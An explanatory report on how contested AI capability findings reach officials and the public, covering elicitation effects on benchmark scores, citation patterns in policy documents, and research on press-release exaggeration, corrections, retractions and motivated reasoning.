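# How contested AI capability findings spread into public and policymaker beliefs

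## AI capability findings and how they reach officials

A capability finding is a result about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or what effect it has when people use it. Companies, universities, independent testing groups and government institutes produce these findings. Officials draw on them when deciding whether to regulate AI, buy it for public services or keep it out of classrooms.

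AI capability findings are awkward evidence to base policy on. Developers release new models every few months, so a result can be out of date before most officials hear of it. Many results also first appear as preprints, which are papers released before peer review, and press coverage can start before other specialists have checked the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment meant for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm.

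### What a finding consists of

Most capability findings come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A benchmark might contain a hundred programming problems with automatic checks, or thousands of exam questions. Other findings come from uplift studies, which are experiments that compare how people perform a task with and without AI. Their results depend on the AI system, who took part, and what the group without AI could use instead, such as a search engine.

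Either kind of finding concerns a specific model, a set of tasks and a comparison with, for example, a human expert or an older system. Its date determines which models counted as frontier models, meaning those among the most capable available at the time. The finding also depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, settings and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance.

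Elicitation gets little attention outside the field, but it can change a score substantially. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a paper on the software through which models plan and use tools, cites a 2025 study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33 percent on a programming benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2 percent with heavy elicitation. Both scores are accurate, and a headline writer could have picked either.

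The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied one part of elicitation more systematically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 much larger budgets of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than testers usually allow. Increasing the budget from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, a similar gain took a proportionally much larger increase, from 64,000 tokens to five million. The extra budget added only about 0.3 percentage points on a software benchmark and a medical one, so no standard correction could convert a score from a small-budget test into the score a larger budget would produce.

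The 12-point gains are rough estimates because the FrontierMath sample held only 12 problems and results varied widely around both averages. Some of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam also came from telling the models whether each answer was right, which a user with an open question cannot do. The gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, which matters more for policy because a test that keeps the same small budget year after year can miss more and more of what frontier models can do. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish scores across a range of budgets instead of a single number. A low-budget score is still useful because it is closer to what someone with little money to spend would get.

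### How "failed 60 percent" becomes "cannot"

Suppose a research group tests model X in March on 100 tasks. In each task, the model must find the clauses in a commercial lease that contradict each other. It gets one attempt at each lease, on default settings and with no tools, and it fails 60 of the tasks. The group writes that model X, tested this way in March, failed 60 percent of these tasks.

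The university's press office sends this out as "Leading AI fails most legal tasks", and a newspaper shortens it to "AI can't do legal work". In October, an adviser to a minister writes in a memo on court backlogs that research shows AI cannot do legal work. Nobody has lied, but the adviser has treated a failure rate as proof that AI cannot do the work at all. The memo also omits the model's name, the month of the test, the 40 leases the model got right, and the fact that it had only one attempt and lacked tools.

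The uncertainty was also left out. A confidence interval is the range of values for an effect that is reasonably compatible with the data. For 60 failures in 100 tasks, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 69 percent. Canada's industry department, ISED, gives a similar example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, where a score of 83 on 100 questions has an interval from 74 to 89, so a model that scores 87 may be no better. ISED wants nearly every evaluation to report such a range, along with its purpose, method, exact model version and settings, limits and any conflict of interest. Few readers can count on getting all of that yet. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in early 2026, it said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

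The same slippage can inflate a result. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, is mainly about companies that test a model on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then announce that it can "reason". The brief suggests asking what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Asking those questions would have stopped the adviser's memo too, but it would not have revealed that model X was by then seven months old.

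A finding like the lease study's can go wrong in public use in three ways. It is a withdrawn finding if its journal, its authors or their institution no longer stand behind it, for example because the group discovered that its scoring program had marked correct answers as failures. It is a misreported finding if people commonly repeat it as something the study did not show, such as "AI can't do legal work." It is a superseded finding if it was sound for the system tested but no longer describes current systems, as would happen if model Y, released in September, handled 90 of the 100 leases.

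Normally only withdrawal produces a formal notice, and even then retracted papers still turn up in policy documents. When someone else overstates a study, a newspaper may correct a plain factual error, but the researchers have nothing to retract. Supersession is even harder to notice, because the paper contains no mistake for its journal to flag and the newer result appears under another title, often from another group. Some findings are already out of date when they are published, because published evaluations commonly test models behind the frontier. These problems can also overlap. By October the lease study had been both misreported and superseded, but anyone who looked it up would have found a respectable paper with no warning attached.

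### Routes into government

News coverage is the most obvious route, and it feeds the others when a staff member reads a headline, a legislator repeats it, or a lobbyist attaches it to a briefing. Its effect on officials' beliefs about AI is hard to measure because there is no record of what they read.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the prominent voices among the witnesses came from the technology industry. At the opening hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not yet do these things. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues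 that senators often dropped the industry's qualifications in this way. The evidence is a set of selected quotations, and some support the argument better than others. Blumenthal clearly presented a forecast as a use, but Senator Dick Durbin, whom Leach quotes for the same point, kept the qualification by using the word "potential" twice.

Legislators' own research services also sometimes run tests. FedScoop, a news site that covers US government technology, reported on a June 2026 hearing at which the director of the Congressional Research Service, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that fewer than 3 percent of AI-written bill summaries had met the service's standards. The service had tried six models over two years. Even when a tester reports directly to legislators, as here, the figure needs to come with its date and the models tested. Tests over two years may mix systems of different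 ages, and a member who remembers only "3 percent" cannot tell how the newest of the six performed. Donfried gave the figure while asking for a recurring $1.6 million, partly to pay for better models, so the service did not treat the result as a permanent limit.

Much research reaches government second-hand, through think tanks. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations through about two million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited policy documents that drew on science, they cited think tanks more often than other agencies or international organisations. Congress did this most, and its committees preferred think tanks aligned with the majority party. The data cover all policy fields and end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't show which AI findings have reached government this way.

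Companies and campaign groups also brief officials directly, often in meetings that leave no public record. Each has reason to choose findings that support its aims. A firm seeking a contract will bring the benchmark its model did well on, and a group that wants a ban will bring examples of failures.

AI capability findings can now also reach officials through chatbots. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. Twenty-seven percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. The most common use was background research on policy. Lawmakers and their staff also use chatbots to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little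 oversight* (2026). A chatbot that answers from its training data can repeat a finding about AI that newer models have made out of date, and Donfried named outdated information among the risks of using AI in Congress.

### Public comments on proposed rules

Public comments provide the most complete written record. Before a US agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite anyone to comment in writing, and consider the responses. Agencies also ask for comments earlier, when they are only gathering information. The file for each request is called a docket.

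Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used these files to find out who brings evidence about AI to American regulators. They searched the government's official journal for AI terms, got 208 results, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The search yielded 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns and some unreadable or supplementary files, which left 2,664 comments.

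The researchers extracted the citations with an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against comments they had marked up by hand. The model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citing sentences, links and references, and about 80 percent of what it returned was correct. That is accurate enough to compare large groups but not to draw fine distinctions. The researchers then sorted the cited sources using pattern-matching rules, scholarly databases, a second AI model and manual checks. Websites made up 54 percent of the sources, research articles about 20 percent, and government and legal sources the rest.

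Business was the largest group of commenters, so the first two columns below compare the other groups with it, for comments of equal length. The last two give the number of research works each group cited and the share that came from the commenter's own organisation.

| Commenter | All citations (business = 1) | Research articles (business = 1) | Research works cited | From own organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
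| Business | 1 | 1 | 748 | 15.6% |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1,146 | 40.3% |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1,302 | 13.7% |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 173 | 15.6% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 443 | 1.6% |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | – |

So universities and civil society groups supply most of the research. Universities' lead is far larger in research articles than in citations overall, while civil society groups cite more of every kind of source. The figure for government bodies is based on few comments and could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14.

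The result goes against a common worry about "information capture", in which firms gain control of a rule by flooding the regulator with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of that in comments alone, and they note that industry has other, stronger channels in the media, lobbying and testimony. However, AI companies publish many of their own test results as reports and blog posts on their own sites, and the study counts such pages as websites without examining their contents. Businesses cited about six websites for every research article. Some of those pages may well contain capability findings, in which case the count of research articles understates how much such evidence firms put in front of regulators.

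The researchers also recorded whether each research article had passed peer review by the day of the comment. Preprints made up 1,867 of the 4,451 citations, or 41.9 percent. The researchers describe this split as nearly even, though peer-reviewed work led by about three to two. The preprint share ranged from 26 percent for trade associations to 51 percent for civil society groups, but no difference between types of commenter remained after the analysis accounted for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisation. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and many of the rest are recent and may still do so.

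AI policy scholars also cite preprints more often than they used to. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) reports that 3 of 108 American papers on AI policy cited at least one arXiv preprint in 2015, compared with 580 of 1,535 in 2024. Citing preprints is sensible in this field because a year's delay can make a result useless. But it also means a docket can still contain an early version of a paper after its authors have revised the numbers.

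Of 779 commenters, 55.8 percent cited their own research or web pages at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 54.8 percent. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Longer comments and comments with more citations tend to contain more self-citations, but large differences between organisations remained after the researchers controlled for both. Universities cited their own research most often by a wide margin, according to the researchers' table, although their discussion says businesses did. Businesses stood out for their use of preprints, which made up 64 percent of the citations to their own research, compared with 38.5 percent for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

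None of this shows whether officials believed the evidence or used it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outcome to test, because many of the dockets have not led to any regulation. They also did not examine how commenters used each citation, so an accurately quoted study and a misrepresented one count the same. They did not separate capability findings from research on other topics, such as copyright or discrimination. Research on other rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But they also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency referred to a comment.

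### The sources governments cite

The sources governments cite in their own documents are closer evidence of what they use. In *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026) collected 1.24 million government documents from 2000 to 2024 that cited at least one policy document or scholarly work. Of these, 52 percent cited only policy documents, 24 percent cited only scholarly work, and 24 percent cited both. Government agencies had written 80 percent of the policy sources, international organisations 11 percent, and think tanks and others 9 percent. The small share for think tanks is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that American agencies relied on think tanks for documents with scientific references and on other government bodies for the rest.

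Governments, then, mostly cite other governments, which puts more references between a capability test and the reader. If one ministry reports that AI fails most legal tasks, a second ministry can cite that report, and the second ministry's readers would have to follow two references back to learn that the claim is about model X as tested in March. A later correction would have to pass through both reports to reach them.

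The sources also come from few places. In documents from African governments, 13.2 percent of policy references were to national sources, compared with 73 percent in the group made up mainly of Western European countries. Worldwide, 43 percent of the cited scholarly works had at least one author at an American institution. Governments also tend to cite works that are already well known. The median cited work had 13 times as many scholarly citations as comparable papers. No one has analyzed AI separately in this way, but these patterns probably allow an error in one prominent American study to spread through the policy documents of many countries, while a less prominent follow-up that corrects it goes uncited.

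This evidence also covers only what documents cite. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger did not try to measure how sources affect decisions, and a document can cite a study for show. Their collection is weighted towards governments that publish a lot online, and it leaves out documents with no references. That omission is large, since even among think-tank documents only 31 percent cite any scholarly work, according to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), and government documents contain fewer scholarly references on average. If an official picked up "AI cannot do this" from a headline, a hearing or a chatbot and repeated it in a memo without a source, none of these counts would include it.

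## How claims spread and what corrections and retractions achieve

In the lease example, a press office, a newspaper and an adviser each left something out when passing on a careful result. Researchers have measured similar omissions in science news and tested what later corrections achieve. Most of their evidence comes from health research and politics, so it applies to AI findings only by analogy.

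### Details lost in sharing

Hwang, Horvát and Romero (2022), in *Information Retention in the Multi-platform Sharing of Science*, followed 9,765 of the scientific articles that people mentioned most online between 2016 and 2019. They collected the text of more than four million posts from news sites, blogs, Facebook, Twitter and Wikipedia. A program picked out the key phrases in each article's abstract, gave each a rank value for its importance, and searched for them in every post:

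score = (sum of the rank values of the phrases found in the post) ÷ (sum of the rank values of all the phrases in the abstract)

A post's score runs from 0 if it contains none of the phrases to 1 if it contains all of them. The researchers then grouped posts into bursts, which are days when an article was mentioned unusually often on one platform, and took the median score in each burst. The typical burst scored 0.12 on blogs, 0.06 on news sites, 0.04 on Facebook and 0.02 on Twitter and Wikipedia. About a third of all bursts scored zero. Length explains only part of the difference, since the news articles were as long as the blog posts but scored half as high.

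An article's first burst usually had the highest score. Scores tended to fall in later bursts, even though anyone posting later could still have read the abstract. One reason may be that Twitter made up a larger share of the later bursts.

The absolute scores probably overstate the loss, because they give no credit for turning jargon into plain English. Comparisons between posts are more reliable. Hwang and colleagues showed academics pairs of posts, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, and asked which had lost more. The answers matched the program's 62 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing, and 90 percent of the time on pairs where at least four of the five academics agreed. The researchers also looked at which phrases survived from one paper, on exercise for cancer patients, and found that posts typically kept numbers and descriptive phrases. If that holds more widely, a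 result such as "60 percent" will survive more often than a test condition such as "one attempt, on default settings".

### Exaggeration in press releases

Scientists often blame reporters for adding claims that go beyond the research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) investigated where such claims came from. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories that followed. Coders looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice that went further than the article's, a causal claim drawn from a correlation, and a conclusion about humans drawn from research on animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale that includes, from weaker to stronger, "linked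 to cancer", "might increase cancer risk" and "increases cancer risk".

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the work with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The table gives both sets of results.

| Kind of exaggeration | Period | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after an accurate release |
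|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause from correlation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Humans from animals or cells | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Humans from animals or cells | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The result for causal claims was almost identical in the two periods, and the result for animal research also held up. The result for advice did not, and Bratton and colleagues think this was partly because of their definition of exaggeration. Their coding rules count a press officer as exaggerating if they report that chocolate may lower the risk of a disease and add that readers should still not eat too much of it.

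Both studies are observational, so they cannot prove that press releases cause the exaggeration in the news. Still, reporters who started from an accurate release rarely added a causal claim of their own. Universities also seem to gain little coverage by overstating. In 2011, 57 percent of releases with an inflated causal claim got news coverage, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Releases that included a caveat about cause were no less likely to get coverage than those without one. However, a Dutch study cited by Bratton and colleagues found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

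Press offices may respond to criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases with overstated causal claims was 28 percent in 2014 and 13 percent in 2015, after the widely publicised paper by Sumner and colleagues. The ranges around the two figures overlap, and something else may have caused the drop.

When an AI company publishes a test result only as a blog post, the post is both the press release and the study, so reporters have no separate journal article to check it against.

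### The warehouse fire

An exaggerated or false claim can keep influencing people's reasoning even after they have heard and accepted a correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

The classic demonstration uses a story about a warehouse fire. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports several experiments with it, and an earlier conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), describes one in detail. Sixty-four students at the University of Michigan read 13 short messages about the fire investigation, one to a page, without turning back. In two of the three groups, the fifth message reported cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders in a closet. One of these groups learned in the next message that the closet had been empty, and the other learned it only in the twelfth. In the third group, the control, the fifth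 message described the closet as empty, and the paint was never mentioned.

After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the explosions. Answers that fitted the paint and gas story averaged 4.0 per student in the group with the immediate correction, 3.5 in the group with the late one, and 1.3 in the control group. Forgetting alone does not explain the difference, because everyone in the late group and 91 percent of the immediate group remembered the correction, and leaving out those who did not remember it did not change the pattern.

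The early correction was no more effective than the late one. If people kept relying on the paint because they could not find and undo every conclusion they had already drawn from it, the late-correction group should have done worse, since it had six more messages to draw conclusions from. Johnson and Seifert think people return to the false detail after the correction because they need it to explain the fire. The 1994 experiments support this. The effect appeared when the detail helped explain what happened, but not when the story mentioned it only in passing, and it shrank when the correction included another plausible cause.

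The 1992 experiment had no group that heard about the paint and never got a correction, so it cannot show how much the corrections helped. Experiments with such a group typically find that a plain retraction halves the number of references to the false detail.

### How much a correction helps

Across many experiments, misinformation has a smaller effect after correction than the fire story suggests. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. It found a correlation of –0.05 between receiving misinformation followed by a correction and holding accurate beliefs afterwards, which is barely distinguishable from zero on a scale where 0 means no relationship and –1 a perfect negative one. The fire story probably produces a larger effect because the correction leaves the fire without an obvious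 cause, and the paint would explain it.

One widely cited estimate for claims about science seemed much less encouraging. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) pooled 205 results from 74 reports and concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, not successful. After Chan and Albarracín fixed some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from –0.04 to 0.26.

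Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this number averages two different measures. Some experiments measured how far a correction moved people away from the false claim, which the analysis counted as positive, while others measured how much of the false belief remained, which it counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Counting the five pounds lost as positive and the five not lost as negative gives an average of zero, even though the dieter lost half the intended weight.

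In a 2025 published reply, Chan and Albarracín defended the combined figure as a measure of whether corrections eliminate a false belief, and noted that only 28 percent of the experiments measured both outcomes. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. They also found signs that researchers leave experiments with ineffective corrections unpublished, which would make 0.39 too high. Simmons advises against relying on any of these averages because the studies differ so much. But both sides' figures roughly agree that people revise false beliefs about science after a correction, though not completely.

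The two sides also disagreed about how often other researchers had misread the 2023 paper. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers (35 percent) that used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracín counted six. One of the 52, with Albarracín as first author, describes the effect of corrections as "negligible". Even among specialists in misinformation, a summary line in the abstract had spread further than the separate correction effect reported inside the paper.

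### The backfire effect

For some years, many people who work on misinformation feared that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported four experiments in which people read mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, with or without a correction. In one, the correction explained that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Among conservatives, 64 percent of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons, compared with 32 percent of those who did not read it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect".

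Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In an early version of their work, reported by the journalism institute Poynter (2016), 8,100 people saw corrections on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and a simpler wording of it did not. The full study, published in 2019, included five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and Wood and Porter concluded that none of the corrections could trigger a backfire.

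Nyhan and Reifler's result held for the people they tested, but it does not describe how people usually respond to corrections. Officials or editors who withhold a correction for fear of making things worse are relying on a result that much larger experiments could not reproduce.

### Fading, and what makes corrections work better

The worry that corrections fade is better supported. Many experiments measure people's beliefs minutes after they read a correction, when its effect is strongest. Researchers who varied the delay found that brief reminders of the accurate information made the benefit last significantly longer. The rate of decay varies by topic and audience, but a single correction in a March briefing is weak protection against the same claim returning in an October memo.

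Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, and came from the original source of the false claim. They worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, or when a long time had passed before the correction. Many AI findings meet all three of these unfavourable conditions. A minister's adviser may first hear a finding from a respected university, then see it in several newspapers, and learn of a problem months later from a group unconnected to the university.

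An earlier meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, *How to Unring the Bell* (2018), found that corrections had a moderate effect overall. It also found that political and marketing claims were harder to correct than health claims. Real misinformation was harder to correct than examples invented for an experiment, so laboratory results may somewhat overstate how well corrections work.

Johnson and Seifert's work suggests that corrections should replace the false explanation, not merely deny it. Appeals to coherence also did better than fact-checking in Walter and Murphy's data. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports that people believed a correction more when its author seemed expert and honest, and that corrections worked better when labelled as a fact-check than as a scientific disagreement.

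The order of the sentences in a correction seems to matter less. Guides for communicators often recommend a "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of fact. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two experiments with 1,046 people, in which the truth sandwich worked well but no better than stating the false claim first and the facts afterwards.

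### Retraction and online attention

All of these experiments showed participants the correction. Outside the laboratory, people have to come across it themselves. Journals correct seriously flawed papers mainly by retracting them. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, studied whether retractions arrive in time.

They gathered 3,985 retracted papers and records of who had mentioned them on 14 online platforms, which they grouped into social media, news, blogs, and reference sites such as Wikipedia. They matched 3,851 of these papers with five unretracted papers each, 19,255 in all. Each match came from the same journal and about the same year as the retracted paper, and had a similar number of authors and a similarly well-cited lead author.

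In the six months after publication, papers that were later retracted got more mentions than the comparison papers on all four kinds of platform. The gap was proportionally larger on news and reference sites, where editors check content, than on social media and blogs. The retracted papers may have got more mentions because flawed papers make more exciting claims, or because attention leads more people to check a paper and find its flaws. Peng and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

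To see whether people were sharing the papers or attacking them, the researchers searched 42,766 tweets for 76 keywords that might indicate criticism, and annotators read the 7,036 tweets that matched. Even without the critical tweets, the retracted papers got more mentions than the other papers.

Mentions of the papers rose after retraction, but mostly because people were discussing the retraction. With those posts removed, the retracted papers got no more attention than the comparison papers. This can't be credited to the retraction, because the extra attention had already gone before the notice appeared. In the last two months before retraction, 80.2 percent of the papers got no mentions, and in the last month 93.6 percent got none. Mentions did not fall any faster after the notice than before it.

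Peng and colleagues conclude that retraction does little to limit the spread of flawed papers online. By the time a paper was retracted, most people who were going to share it had already done so, which left little spread to limit. The study measures mentions rather than beliefs, so it cannot show how many early readers later heard about the retraction and changed their minds, though the burst of posts about retractions suggests that some did hear.

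Even before retraction, tweets about the retracted papers were more likely to express doubt or criticism than tweets about other papers, and the difference was clearest five to six months after publication. But a paper's share of critical tweets was unrelated to how much coverage it got outside Twitter, so these doubts apparently did not reduce news coverage. Criticism is also only a weak sign that a paper is flawed, since sound papers attract it too.

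### Who keeps citing retracted work

Researchers have more reason than newspaper readers to check whether a paper has been retracted, yet they continue to cite retracted papers. *On the shoulders of fallen giants* (Woo and Walsh, 2024) examined 2,123 retracted articles and the 94,871 articles that cited them. About 38 percent of the citations came after the retraction. The average share per retracted paper was higher, at 44 percent, because the most heavily cited papers had a lower share.

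Few researchers who cited a paper after its retraction seem to have known it was retracted. Woo and Walsh searched 4,777 passages containing such citations, and only 83 of them, or 1.7 percent, included the word "retracted" or a close variant. They also read 20 passages citing papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier for serious misconduct, such as inventing data. None of the 20 mentioned the retraction or criticised the work.

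Woo and Walsh then examined who was citing papers after their retraction. To measure how far apart two articles were in subject, they used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers and compared the lists. Citations from more distant fields were more likely to come after the retraction. The effect was more than twice as large when the retracted paper had appeared in a high-impact journal, even though retractions there should be easier to notice. Woo and Walsh infer that authors working outside their own field partly rely on a journal's reputation instead of reading the paper.

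An increase of one standard deviation in distance raised the chance that a citation came after the retraction by about 0.8 percentage points for ordinary journals and 1.9 for high-impact ones, so distance explains only a small part of the 38 percent. This effect is still a plausible model for policy writing, where an official with no training in the field cites a study largely because a famous journal published it.

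Malkov and colleagues (2023) found that policy documents had cited 2.3 percent of retracted papers, and that positive citations were twice as common as negative ones. The 2.3 percent is a share of retracted papers, so it doesn't show how many policy documents rely on retracted work. The balance of citations is more worrying, because policy authors who took a position on a retracted paper usually cited it as support.

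Reference works are also slow to reflect retractions. On Wikipedia, citations of retracted papers have gone uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in that time.

### AI assistants as a new channel

The Penta survey found that officials increasingly use chatbots for background research, so it matters whether chatbots recognise retracted work. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles. The study used articles that had attracted a lot of attention in news, Wikipedia and social media, because the retractions of famous papers were the most likely to be in a model's training data.

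In September 2024, researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the research quality of 217 articles, including retracted ones, from their titles and abstracts. The model rated each article 30 times, and none of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. It rated 190 of the articles fairly highly, in some cases as "world leading". The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted articles was true. It answered yes or gave another positive response about two-thirds of the time.

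The first result is striking, but the test was indirect because the researchers never asked whether an article had been retracted. About a third of the articles had no plain retraction or withdrawal, only a correction, a replacement, an expression of concern or criticism elsewhere. The model's training data also ended in October 2023, so the model could not have learned about later retractions. The two-thirds figure also needs care, because a claim in a retracted paper can still be true if other research supports it. But at least one of the claims the model endorsed had been shown to be false more than a decade earlier.

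GPT-4o-mini is several model generations old, and many assistants in 2026 can search the web while answering, so they can find a retraction notice issued after their training ended. The 2024 result is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often current systems fail. But search only partly removes the weakness that result showed, because the assistant still has to look for a notice and connect it to the right paper. If it instead finds an old news story, or a government report that cites the paper without a warning, it can still repeat the claim.

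### False claims and outdated ones

Nearly all of this research is about claims that were wrong from the start. Chan and Albarracín define the misinformation they studied as false claims about scientific evidence or measurement. The closet in the fire story never held any paint, and a retraction normally means that a journal should not have published the paper. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to withdrawn studies of AI, such as one set in a laboratory and another about classrooms, and to misreported findings, where the popular version was never true.

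An adviser who accurately remembers a superseded finding, such as the lease result after model Y's release, is wrong only in applying it to current systems. Johnson and Seifert's advice to supply a replacement may also apply here, since "a newer model handles 90 of the 100 leases" gives the adviser a new figure to use. But their experiments tested replacements for a false explanation, and people may remember an outdated measurement that was once correct differently.

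## Motivated reasoning among the public and officials

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. The adviser who misreported the lease study had no particular wish for AI to fail, but a court clerk who fears losing work might, while a firm that sells legal software would want it to succeed. If motivated reasoning is common among officials, accurate reporting and prompt corrections will achieve less than the research on corrections suggests. Psychologists and political scientists have mostly studied it with questions about guns, taxes and public services, and none of the experiments described here used evidence about AI.

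### Skin cream and gun control

The best-known test is by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. Some people read that the study had tested a new cream for skin rashes. Others read that it had compared cities that banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The numbers were the same every time, but the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants so that the data pointed the other way. One version of the gun table looked like this, with the last column added here:

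| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose less often in the cities with a ban. The top row has more cities, so the rows have to be compared by proportion. Most people instead notice that 223 is much larger than 75, or than 107, and conclude that the ban made crime worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer, and 59 percent of participants answered incorrectly.

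Participants also took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. In the skin cream versions, 75 percent of the top tenth on this test answered correctly, and political views made no meaningful difference. In the gun versions, only 57 percent of the top tenth answered correctly.

Among people with low numeracy scores, those whose politics favoured the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to give it than those whose politics favoured the wrong one. Among people with high scores, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues think numerate people accepted their first impression of the table if it suited their politics and looked more closely only if it didn't.

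They argue that reasoning this way can make sense for the individual. One citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, but a person can lose friends for holding the "wrong" one. They also think this happens rarely, because few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example.

The claim that numeracy makes the bias worse is based on the 20-point difference between the two gaps. That difference had a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

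### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that numeracy increased it. Kahan objected to the word "replicate", telling them in an email that their study differed from his in important ways, including the number of participants and how widely they varied in numeracy and ideology. The email was published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog.

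Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was suitable. Each participant read a table about one of five divisive topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The estimated difference between how much numeracy helped when the answer suited their politics and when it didn't was almost exactly zero. On gun control alone, the less numerate half showed the larger political bias, though this reversal could be due to chance.

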